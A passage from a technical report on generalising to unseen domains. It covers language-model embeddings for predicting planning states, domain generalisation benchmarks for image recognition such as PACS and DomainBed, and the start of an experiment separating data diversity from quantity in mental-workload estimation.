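The rows are not strictly comparable, because the wrong candidates change from one test to another. Candidates from the whole domain are easy to rule out because most involve different objects from the right answer. Candidates from the same problem share all its objects and differ from the right answer in only a few facts. Next states in alternative plans often differ from it in a single fact, which explains why new plans for familiar problems (51.2%) look harder than entirely new problems (54.6%). When Shlomi and colleagues scored both settings step by step along whole plans, the head still got 51.2% on new plans but only 10.1% on new problems. It ranked the right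 next state in the top five at every step for 22.6% of the new plans and 3.3% of the plans in new problems.

The 99.7% in the first row is also less impressive than it looks. The same step can occur in several plans and so appear in both the training and the test data, and predicting that nothing changes already does well here. But the head did more than memorise. With each state's embedding replaced by an arbitrary identifier, it ranked the right Logistics state first 8.3% of the time, against 96.3% with the embeddings.

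The 54.6% on unseen problems is an average across domains, which range from 25.9% in Depot to 76.2% in Goldminer. New problems are difficult partly because they bring new objects. In Ferry, 57.6% of the test steps apply an action to a combination of objects that never occurred with it in training, although every kind of action did occur. The figure is 65.5% in Logistics and 11.7% in Goldminer.

Each domain has only five to ten problems, so holding out a fifth of them leaves one or two for testing. Shlomi and colleagues used three random seeds, but in the three domains they checked, two of the seeds held out the same problems. Those two seeds' scores differed by 1.5 points because of randomness in training. The third seed held out different problems, and its scores differed from the other two by 11.0 points. The choice of test problems therefore affects the scores far more than randomness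 in training does, and the published error bars understate the uncertainty.

### The cost of sharing one head

The fourth test measures how much performance drops when one shared head replaces the nine specialists. Trained on all nine domains at once, the shared head scored 37.2% on unseen problems, 17 points below the specialists' average. It therefore kept about two-thirds of their score.

| Domain | Training and test steps (thousands) | Specialist, unseen problems | Shared model, unseen problems | Difference | Leave-one-domain-out |
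|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 43 | 49.1% | 36.9% | −12.2 | 5.2% |
| Depot | 13 | 25.9% | 18.9% | −7.0 | 5.6% |
| Ferry | 225 | 40.6% | 37.7% | −2.9 | 9.0% |
| Floortile | 167 | 68.8% | 52.0% | −16.8 | 7.9% |
| Goldminer | 52 | 76.2% | 46.0% | −30.2 | 6.4% |
| Grid | 664 | 74.9% | 32.6% | −42.3 | 12.3% |
| Logistics | 47 | 53.7% | 24.8% | −28.9 | 15.8% |
| Rovers | 509 | 54.4% | 51.9% | −2.5 | 12.6% |
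| Satellite | 1,249 | 47.5% | 34.3% | −13.2 | 8.4% |

The head trained on all the domains jointly, so the experiment could not have detected catastrophic forgetting, and the 17 points are interference. An earlier version of the paper wrongly credited the shared model with avoiding forgetting.

The shared model did worse than the specialist in every domain, so there is no sign of positive transfer. The loss was largest in Grid, which supplied more than a fifth of all steps, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason there. The smallest losses were in Ferry and Rovers. However, the shared model's score in Ferry has a standard error of 14 points, so the differences for individual domains are only rough estimates.

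Two causes seem plausible. The shared head may be too small to hold nine sets of rules, since it is the same size as each specialist's. Joint training may also give it too little practice at telling nearly identical states apart. Shlomi and colleagues point out that even a specialist's training batches mix steps from different problems, while the test candidates all come from one problem. If the shared head's batches also mix domains, most of the wrong answers in a batch will be states from other domains, which are very easy to reject. Training a larger head, or filling each batch from a single domain, would help show which cause matters more.

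### Leaving a domain out

When a whole domain was left out of training, the head averaged 9.2% on that domain, 5 percentage points better than an untrained head. The best comparison is with the specialists in the first test, because their wrong candidates also came from the whole domain. Those specialists scored 99.7%, so training on the other domains closed about 5% of the gap between an untrained head and a specialist.

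Comparing the trained heads with an untrained one makes them look better than they are, because an untrained head is a weak baseline. In the first test, the rule that nothing changes scored 49.6% in Ferry, 73.2% in Goldminer and 98.2% in Logistics. This rule needs no training, and the candidates in the leave-one-domain-out runs are drawn from the same source, so it should do about as well there. The trained heads scored 9.0%, 6.4% and 15.8% in those domains. For a new planning domain, comparing the language model's embeddings directly should therefore work much better than using a head trained on eight other domains. One likely reason is that the head shrinks 8,192 numbers to 128, which keeps the distinctions that mattered in the training domains but loses many that matter in the new one.

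The one partial success came from training on a single domain. A head trained only on Ferry scored 22.3% in Logistics, the best of the 72 possible pairs. Shlomi and colleagues attribute this to both domains being about transporting things between locations. That's plausible, but a shared theme should help in both directions, and a head trained on Logistics scored only 7.7% in Ferry, though Ferry does have almost five times as much data. Logistics also seems easy to score in. It had the highest average score across all the training domains, at 9.9%, and a head trained on Grid scored 14.3% there. So some of the 22.3% may come from easy candidates.

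Training on more domains did not reliably help either. The head trained on all eight other domains, including Ferry, scored 15.8% in Logistics, less than the head trained on Ferry alone. In five of the nine domains, the head trained on the best single domain outscored the head trained on all eight others. A developer could not have known in advance which domain to choose, but the result suggests that adding unrelated domains can reduce the benefit of training on a related one.

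### Why the embeddings barely register an action

To find out what limits the head, Shlomi and colleagues kept it fixed and changed only how they turned states into numbers for unseen problems in Ferry, Logistics and Goldminer.

| Method | Mean Hit@5 |
|---|---|
| Rules inferred from the symbolic facts (no head) | 99.8% |
| Head with counts of character sequences | 79.4% |
| Head with word counts | 79.1% |
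| Head with Llama-3.3-70B embeddings | 56.8% |
| Predicting that nothing changes (no head) | 36.5% |
| Head with random numbers for each state | 4.8% |

The character method counts how often each sequence of three to five characters (a character n-gram) occurs in the text. It has no information about what words mean, yet it scored more than 22 points higher than a language model with 70 billion weights. Both used the same head, so the language model's lower score must have come from its embeddings.

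The embedding has to summarise a whole prompt, which describes the problem and the goal before it lists the current facts. An action changes only a few of those facts, so the embedding hardly changes. Shlomi and colleagues measured this with BGE-M3, a smaller embedding model, and found a cosine similarity between 0.997 and 0.999 between a state and the next one in all three domains. Shuffling the order of the facts in a state, which doesn't change its meaning, moved the embedding 13% further than a real action did. A head working from these embeddings therefore has to detect the effect of an action from differences no larger than those caused by reordering the facts. Counts of words or character sequences stay almost the same when the facts are reordered, and a changed fact shows up directly in them.

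On familiar problems, the head can learn to use these tiny differences because it was trained on thousands of similar states. New problems have new objects and a new goal, which shift the embedding in ways unrelated to the action.

Templates generated the text, so the same fact always appears in the same words, which favours simple counts in this comparison. If people described the states freely, the counts would change with every paraphrase and might lose their advantage. Shlomi and colleagues didn't test free-form text, where a language model ought to be most useful.

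The near-perfect method in the table compares the lists of facts before and after one example of an action, without using the embeddings or the head. It notes which facts appeared and which disappeared, and replaces the names of the objects with placeholders. From the Ferry example, it derives the rule that unloading any car *x* at any location *y* makes "*x* is at *y*" and "the ferry is empty" true and "*x* is on the ferry" false. One example per kind of action is enough in most domains. Goldminer is an exception, because the effect of firing the laser depends on what is in the cell. The method needs the symbolic facts, which are not available for ordinary text, so Shlomi and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. It shows that the training problems contain almost everything needed to handle new problems in the same domain.

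Changing the language model helps somewhat. Replacing BGE-M3 (568 million weights) with Llama-3.3-70B raised the score on unseen problems from 36.3% to 54.6% across all nine domains. Shlomi and colleagues also unfroze BGE-M3 by training a small set of extra weights inside it, then had it rank every state in the domain instead of 128. On unseen problems, the unfrozen model ranked the right state first 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the frozen one. Unfreezing worked best when they trained the head first. Unfreezing the language model from the start gave 6.2%, and in two of nine runs did worse than leaving it frozen.

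### Two explanations for the failure in unseen domains

The evidence about embeddings comes from unseen problems. The failure in unseen domains has two possible explanations, which Shlomi and colleagues do not separate. One again involves the embeddings. In their plots, each domain's embeddings formed a separate cluster, for both small and large language models. A head trained on eight domains has therefore had no training in the region where the ninth domain's embeddings lie.

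The other explanation is that the head has no information about the new rules. It learns what particular actions do, and the text of an action, such as pick-up(C), doesn't list its effects. Better embeddings might not help with that. Even the near-perfect rule method scores zero in an unseen domain, because it has no examples of the new actions to learn from.

A capable language model can often work out the effects from the text alone. Shlomi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, the same 128 candidates as in their first test and no training examples. It chose the right state 44% of the time in Ferry and 92% in Logistics. The leave-one-domain-out heads, whose wrong candidates also came from the whole domain, ranked the right state first 1.8% of the time in Ferry and 3.3% in Logistics. So the second explanation cannot be complete, at least for actions with meaningful names.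 These puzzles may well have been in GPT-5.4's training data, though, since most are standard public benchmarks.

Kokel and colleagues found substantial transfer when they trained the language model itself. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on questions about eight domains and tested it on five others. Each question began with a description of the domain in English. On multiple-choice questions about what is true after an action, where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy rose from 28% to 82% in the unseen domains and reached 94% in the training domains. Each unseen-domain score is based on only 50 questions. Some of the gain probably came from learning the question format, but a model that had learned only the format would have stayed near 25%.

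Unfreezing the weights is not enough for a model to write whole plans in unseen domains, however. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion weights to write complete plans in ten domains. Its input included each domain's formal definition, which lists the effects of every action. In the ten domains, 82.9% of its plans for new problems were valid. In two unseen domains, it produced no valid plans for 500 problems. Most of its actions there were legal, so it was making some use of the new rules, but it went in loops or wandered without reaching the goal. Scoring only complete plans misses that partial success and is a much harsher test than predicting one step, which may explain much of the contrast with Kokel and colleagues' result.

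The wording also mattered in that experiment. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with an arbitrary symbol, in both training and testing, the share of valid plans in the ten familiar domains fell from 82.9% to 71.4%. It fell from 98% to zero in Maintenance but rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld. The symbols also changed from one problem to the next, so the model lost both the meanings of the names and their consistency.

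Transfer is easier when the network doesn't have to learn the rules of each domain. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a language model learned to choose which of 21 specialised agents should work next on a planning problem. After it trained on seven domains, its success rate in four others was within about 5 points of its rate in the training domains on one group of problems and within about 8 points on another. Its success rate dropped most in domains whose vocabulary differed sharply from the training data, including a version of Blocksworld with disguised names.

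## Recognising objects in photographs, sketches and paintings

Each planning domain has rules of its own, which a network cannot work out from other domains. Image recognition looks easier in this respect. A dog in a sketch is still a dog, so the link between the object and its label stays the same and only the look of the pictures changes. In image recognition, the task of transferring to an unseen domain goes by the name of domain generalisation. (In a related task, domain adaptation, the network gets unlabelled images from the new domain in advance.)

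PACS, which Da Li and colleagues released in 2017, is the best-known dataset for recognising objects across different kinds of image. It is named after its four domains, which are photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as giraffe, house and person, so guessing would score about 14%. With only four domains, PACS suits leave-one-domain-out evaluation, in which a network trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth. This became the standard test for PACS and similar datasets. Li and colleagues also published a baseline called Deep-All, which starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web images, most of them photographs. The network then trains jointly on the three training domains. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), later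 studies also started from ImageNet pretraining but used larger networks as they appeared. Researchers call this plain joint training empirical risk minimisation, but this report calls it ordinary training.

### Features that mean the same thing in every domain

Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows, which usually stand on pasture in photographs, and camels, which usually stand on sand. A network trained on such photographs could learn to label any animal on grass a cow, and would then mislabel a camel in a field. Invariance methods aim to keep only the features whose link to the label holds in every training domain, in the hope that it will also hold in an unseen domain.

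One theoretical root of these methods is an error bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a task with two classes, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

The classifier $h$ belongs to some family $\mathcal H$, such as all the classifiers that one network design can represent. Suppose $h$ was trained on photos, the source domain $S$, and must now label sketches, the target domain $T$.

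- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are its error rates on sketches and on photos.
- $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how differently the family behaves in the two domains. Take any two classifiers from the family, and compare how often they disagree on photos with how often they disagree on sketches. Half the divergence is the largest such gap over all pairs.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, on photos plus on sketches, that any single classifier in the family can reach.

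If a classifier gets 5% of photos wrong, the largest gap in disagreement is 20 points, and the best single classifier gets 3% of photos and 7% of sketches wrong, then the first classifier's error on sketches is at most 35%. This is the sum 5 + 20 + 3 + 7.

The proof compares $h$ with that best single classifier, $h^*$. On sketches, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on sketches exceeds their rate on photos by at most half the divergence. On photos, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the bound.

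The divergence doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

The bound is weaker than it looks, though. If two classifiers in the family agree on every photo and disagree on every sketch, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Photos and sketches are so easy to tell apart that the family of classifiers a large network can represent probably contains such a pair. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labelled sketches, and even estimating the divergence requires unlabelled ones, which domain generalisation rules out.

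Still, the bound suggests learning features that make the training domains hard to tell apart. CORAL does this by matching the mean and covariance of the features across domains. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. However, changing the features also changes $\lambda$, so either method can fail even when the matching is perfect. Suppose the method matches photos of cats with sketches of dogs, and photos of dogs with sketches of cats. The two domains are then indistinguishable and the error on photos is zero, yet every sketch gets the wrong label. The bound still holds, because $\lambda$ has risen to 1. Labels prevent this mix-up among the training domains, but nothing prevents it in the domain left out.

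In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which matches the link between features and labels instead of the features themselves. It looks for a feature extractor $\phi$ and a final classifier $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^{e}(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^{e}(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e,$$

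where $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$. In words, the same classifier has to be the best possible one in each training domain taken separately.

Their test case uses images of handwritten digits in red or green. The label says whether a digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9), but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, describe the standard version, in which the colour agrees with the label to a different extent in each of three domains:

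| Agreement with the label | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Across the first two domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so a model trained on them in the ordinary way relies on colour and gets about 10% accuracy in domain 3. The only sign of this problem in the training data is that colour is less reliable in domain 2 than in domain 1. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the best weight on colour is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in domain 1 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 in domain 2. No single weight is best in both, so features that include colour violate IRM's constraint. The best weight on shape is 1.1 in both domains. IRM should therefore rely on shape, which lowers accuracy by 10 points in the training domains but raises it by 65 in domain 3. If colour had matched the label 90% of the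 time in both training domains, the constraint would not have ruled colour out.

### Ordinary training catches up

Two of the four researchers behind IRM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later tested whether such methods work in practice. They released the software for their 2020 study as DomainBed, which became the field's standard testbed. The study compared ordinary training with IRM, CORAL, DANN and five other methods. Two of the five also match features across domains. Of the other three, Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG repeatedly simulates transfer from some training domains to others.

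On the five collections of real images, every method used the same ResNet-50 (an image network with 50 layers) pretrained on ImageNet, and the same random cropping, flipping and colour changes to vary the training images. Each method was also tried with 20 randomly chosen settings for each left-out domain. This table shows the average accuracy on the left-out domains, in percent, with settings chosen on data from the training domains.

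| Dataset | What differs between domains | Classes | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Link between colour and label | 2 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Rotated digits | Angle | 10 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | Source of the photos | 5 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| PACS | Style | 7 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| OfficeHome | Style | 65 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 |
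| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 10 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| DomainNet | Style | 345 | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Average | | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |

CORAL, the best method on average, beat ordinary training by 0.2 points. The last column overstates the advantage of the specialised methods because it shows the best one for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results. The best method varies by dataset; for example, it was DANN on VLCS and Mixup on OfficeHome. IRM scored a point below ordinary training, mostly because of its results on DomainNet.

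Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets they compared, for example scoring 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from their larger network, image variations and careful tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation. Because tied averages don't show why each method falls short, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into components.

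The 52% on coloured digits, though close to chance, is an average of very different results. When domain 3 is left out, ordinary training should follow colour and score about 10%. When domain 1 or 2 is left out, colour usually matches the label in one training domain and usually doesn't in the other. Colour then predicts almost nothing overall, so the network has to use shape and should score about 75%. The mean of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, close to the measured 52.0. IRM, which was designed to solve this problem, scored 51.8, so it probably also failed when domain 3 was left out.

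### Choosing settings without the answer

That failure may have more to do with model selection than with the training method. A network that has learned to use shape is 75% accurate in the training domains, while one that has learned to use colour is 85% accurate. Selecting networks by their accuracy in the training domains therefore favours those that use colour and rejects the shape-based networks that IRM is designed to find.

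DomainBed reports results under three rules for choosing settings:

- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside a fifth of the images from each training domain, and choose the settings that do best on them. The table above uses this rule.
- **Nested leave-one-domain-out.** Leave out a second domain, and choose the settings that do best there.
- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the settings that do best in the left-out domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

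The coloured digits show how the oracle leaks information about the unseen domain. With domain 3 left out, nothing in the training data shows that the link between colour and label will reverse. Testing 20 networks on images from domain 3 and keeping the best one reveals the reversal, even if no network trains on those images. The oracle raised IRM's average accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, and that of ordinary training from 52.0% to 58.5%. IRM therefore looked almost 12 points better with the oracle, although the two methods were level without it. The oracle had this effect even though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 tries and did not allow early stopping.

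The leak is smaller on natural images but still matters. Across all seven datasets, the oracle raised the average for ordinary training by 1.9 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst of the nine methods under training-domain validation.

Nested leave-one-domain-out avoids the leak. To measure transfer to sketches in PACS, a developer puts the sketches aside and takes these steps:

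1. For each of the 20 settings, train one network on photos and art and test it on cartoons, train a second on photos and cartoons and test it on art, and train a third on art and cartoons and test it on photos.
2. Average the three scores for each setting, and keep the setting with the highest average.
3. Train a new network with that setting on photos, art and cartoons together.
4. Test this network once on the sketches.

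This takes 61 networks instead of 20 for each test domain, or 244 instead of 80 for all four. Reusing networks saves about half of the work, since a network trained on photos and art can help choose settings whether the final test is on sketches or cartoons.

Despite the extra work, the nested rule did worse in DomainBed, where ordinary training averaged 63.8%, down from 67.0% under training-domain validation. Most of the drop came from coloured digits, where accuracy fell to 34.2%. The other six datasets lost less than a point on average. Accuracy on coloured digits probably collapsed because two training domains are too few. With domain 1 left out, for example, the inner runs train on domain 2 and test on domain 3, and then the reverse. A network that follows colour scores only 10% to 20% in those tests, but one that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule favours settings that barely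 train the network. Even with more domains, the inner networks train on one domain fewer than the final network, so the settings that work best for them may not be best for the final network.

A subtler leak is still possible, because whoever chooses the ranges of settings to search may already know from earlier work what does well in the left-out domains. Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained network on several unseen domains at once, since it is harder to tune one set of settings to all of them. They tried this on datasets with six domains, training on three and testing on the other three. On one split of NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied surroundings, choosing the settings separately for each test domain raised accuracy by 0.49 points over training-domain validation, while choosing one group of settings for all three raised it by only 0.10. On one split of DomainNet,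 the gain shrank less, from 0.82 to 0.53.

Gains of half a point are small, but the differences between the methods are small too. Testing on several domains is also more realistic, since a developer releases one model and cannot retune it for each place where people use it. However, it needs datasets with many domains, and PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome have only four each.

### Styles that pretraining already covered

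Yu and colleagues also suspected that part of the accuracy on the left-out domain came from ImageNet rather than from the training domains. On PACS, they compared training only the last layer of the pretrained network, which kept what the network had learned from ImageNet, with training the whole network. They also measured the statistical distance between each PACS domain and ImageNet.

| Left-out domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
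|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art painting | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoon | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketch | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Training the whole network on art, cartoons and sketches did not improve accuracy on photos, so the 97% accuracy there mostly reflects ImageNet pretraining. On sketches, training the whole network raised accuracy by 31 points, and this gain must have come from the other three domains. A plain average over the four domains combines these different cases. On OfficeHome, training the whole network lowered average accuracy from 67.9% to 65.5%. One explanation is overlap with ImageNet. Another, which Yu and colleagues also mention, is that further training can damage features that were already good, which would be a form of forgetting.

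The pattern disappeared when they switched to networks pretrained without labels, which learn from ImageNet's pictures but not its category names. The switch also changed the ranking of ten methods on five datasets. RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth or sixth, depending on the network. IRM rose from ninth to seventh in both new rankings. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of the training, came first in every ranking and beat ordinary training by 2 to 3.3 points. The new rankings also agreed better with a ranking of networks trained from scratch, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 compared with 0.26 for the old ranking, although ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

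These recommendations have not replaced the old protocol. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with training-domain validation, as DomainBed did in 2020.

Many researchers have moved from ImageNet to CLIP, which was pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports how accurate a CLIP model is on the DomainBed datasets with no further training. It got 97.0% on PACS. The best combination of methods got 97.2%, as did a network trained on all four domains, including the one under test, so new methods have no room left to improve on PACS. Ordinary training on the other three domains lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy to 85.2%, so it forgot far more than it learned. Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset, is still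 hard. CLIP got 33.2% there, the best method got 58.5%, and a network trained on examples from every location got 92.4%.

In the same study, CLIPood, the best single method, scored 84.7% on the images that the pretrained CLIP had matched well with their labels and 57.1% on the others. Some of that drop has nothing to do with pretraining, because the badly matched images often show small objects in cluttered scenes. Even networks that trained on the tested domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%, so more than half of CLIPood's drop may reflect images that are hard for any network. CORAL did slightly worse than ordinary training on both groups.

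Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how much CLIP's accuracy on renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like) depends on having such images in its pretraining data. On cleaned test sets of renditions, a network trained only on natural images scored 17.8%, while one trained on equally many images drawn at random from the unfiltered web collection scored 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and hardly changed accuracy on natural images. Networks trained only on natural images had a similar disadvantage on most rendition test sets at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone did not close the gap.

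The 17.8% is still far above chance, so there is some transfer from photographs to renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also finds partial transfer. When researchers trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of domains, a more diverse mixture improved performance in an unseen domain, though not as much as training on similar images from that domain. Sketches and clip art helped most with each other, while adding infographics and quick drawings last slightly lowered accuracy on clip art. Similar doubts arise with language models, whose pretraining text may cover the subjects on which researchers later test them.

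### The defence of invariance methods

Researchers who still work on invariance methods have several replies to DomainBed, one of which is that the test is wrong. In many popular benchmarks, including those where ordinary training wins, networks that do better in the training domains also do better in the unseen one. If misleading features like grass or colour did much harm, some networks would do better in the training domains and worse in the unseen one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern arises because the benchmarks don't contain shifts that turn a useful feature into a harmful one. In their view, ordinary training does well on these benchmarks because they lack the problem that invariance methods are meant to solve.

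This seems right about most of DomainBed. As *Spawrious* (2023) also notes, coloured digits are the only part of it with such a misleading link built in. In PACS the style changes, but a giraffe is still labelled a giraffe, so a tie there is weak evidence against IRM. But the defence succeeds only if invariance methods win where misleading links do reverse, and if such reversals are common enough in real data to matter.

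The best evidence for the first of these comes from Li and colleagues. They first train a network to predict the domain from an image and its label. The label and the shape of the digit don't help to tell domains 1 and 2 apart, so the network has to learn about colour. The method then pairs each training image with one that has similar colour features but a different label. In the balanced data, colour no longer helps to predict the label, so ordinary training has to rely on shape. They balance the validation images in the same way, so model selection no longer favours colour either. Accuracy averaged 71.2% over the three left-out domains, and was 69.7% in domain 3, where following colour would give about 10%. The maximum possible score is 75% because of randomness in the labels. Training and model selection used only the training domains.

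The problem was still built to suit the method, so results on it may not carry over to real data. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) found that specialised methods were more robust than ordinary training to the combination of wrong labels and misleading features in synthetic tests, but not reliably so on real benchmarks. They conjecture that misleading features do less damage in practice than the theory suggests.

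Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply that averages may be hiding the damage. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they search for groups of unseen-domain images on which better accuracy in the training domains no longer goes with better accuracy in the unseen one, and they find such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search like this could find such a group by chance in any large test set, so it matters whether the images belong together for a reason, and they report that the groups are coherent.

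Other defenders think earlier methods looked for the wrong kind of invariance. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, argue that feature vectors have too many dimensions to match reliably, so they match the distribution of losses across domains instead, which needs only one number per image. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) allows for features that keep their meaning in only some of the training domains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes the pretrained network so that differences in score come from the training method alone. IRM and ordinary training tied on PACS at 62.2%, and a new causal method gained 2.1 points there, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. Those gains are larger than most in DomainBed, but freezing the network also lowers accuracy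 considerably, as Yu and colleagues' results on sketches show.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that forcing the whole network to ignore style destroys knowledge it needs, and that only the final classification should ignore style. To approximate a model that had never seen certain styles, they first trained CLIP to treat DomainNet images like random noise, using other training data to preserve most of its general ability. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet sketches, but also from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet. They then trained this model further with several methods, mainly on ImageNet, and tested each resulting model on 33 datasets.

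| Method | Average accuracy on 33 datasets |
|---|---|
| No further training | 45.5% |
| DANN, which hides the domain from the whole image network | 47.5% |
| Ordinary further training | 49.0% |
| Style-blind final classification | 52.1% |

Son and colleagues' method, in the last row, adds a second output to CLIP that learns to recognise style from 4,096 artificial images in 512 styles. A penalty discourages correlation between the style output and the class output. Adding the style images without the penalty raised the average only to 49.1%, so most of the benefit depends on keeping the two outputs independent. On the datasets least like ImageNet, the method performed only about as well as the model with no further training.

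The training domains cannot prove that an invariance extends to a new domain, whichever kind of invariance a method relies on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this of every method, including ordinary training. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) makes the assumption explicit. Its method takes a diagram of the causes behind the data, marked with what may change between domains, and looks for the best classifier under those assumptions. For someone who only wants to classify cartoons, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest the easier option of collecting a small labelled set of cartoons. Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues support this suggestion, because networks that had trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

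## Estimating mental workload across laboratory tasks, driving and games

Adding a training domain also adds data, so when a network trained on several domains does better in an unseen one, the improvement could come from the variety of the data or from its quantity. The planning experiments could not separate these two effects, because the largest planning domain had almost a hundred times as many steps as the smallest.

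In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues ran an experiment that does separate them. Their networks estimate a person's mental workload from signals such as heart activity and pupil size. A car or a game could use such an estimate to demand less of an overloaded user.

### Signals, tasks and labels

The data come from 83 people in 96 sessions, and cover four domains:

- **n-back**, a laboratory memory test. Participants watch a series of symbols and press a button when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier.
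- **Driving** in a simulator, sometimes with extra tasks such as managing a song playlist.
- ***Overcooked! 2***, a video game about cooking orders against the clock.
- ***Hogwarts Legacy***, a video game in which participants flew a broom through rings.

One group of 51 people did the driving and the n-back. Another group of 37 played both games and did the n-back. Five people were in both groups.

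For the transfer tests, the networks received the heart's electrical activity, pulse, sweating, shoulder muscle activity, breathing, skin temperature, pupil size and gaze. Oppelt and colleagues cut the recordings into 40-second windows, with a new window starting every 20 seconds. They labelled each window as low or high workload by task difficulty, with 1-back as low and 3-back as high, for example. In driving and *Hogwarts Legacy*, however, the low class contains only resting baselines, so a network trained on those domains learns to tell the task from rest rather than an easy task from a hard one.

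They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random high-workload window above a random low-workload one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the network tends to rank the windows in the wrong order.

All the networks in the transfer tests were ConvNeXts, which slide small learned filters along the signals. Oppelt and colleagues used two sizes, small and base, which have the same number of layers, but base is a third wider. They call these two architectures, but agreement between two sizes of one design is weaker evidence than agreement between two different designs.

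### Separating diversity from quantity

Oppelt and colleagues left out each domain in turn, from both training and model selection. For each left-out domain, they compared three kinds of network:

- A **single-source** network trained on just one of the other three domains.
- A **size-matched** network trained on all three, after cutting the data to the number of windows per class that the single source had.
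- A **full-size** network trained on all the data from all three.

The size-matched and single-source networks trained on equal amounts of data, so the difference between their scores isolates diversity. The full-size and size-matched networks trained on the same mixture of domains, so the difference between them isolates quantity. Together, the two differences make up the whole advantage of the full-size network:

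$$L_{\text{full}}-L_{\text{single}}=\underbrace{(L_{\text{matched}}-L_{\text{single}})}_{\text{diversity}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{full}}-L_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{quantity}}$$

Here $L$ is the AUROC in the left-out domain. For example, with the n-back left out, the full-size base network scored 0.113 higher than the one trained only on *Overcooked! 2*. Diversity accounts for 0.103 of this difference and quantity for 0.010.

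With size matching, each window from a new domain replaces one from the original source, so the diversity figure is negative if the original source was more useful.

### What the extra domains did

This table shows both differences for every pairing of a left-out domain with a single source. Asterisks mark the differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

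| Left out | Single source | Diversity (base) | Diversity (small) | Quantity (base) | Quantity (small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
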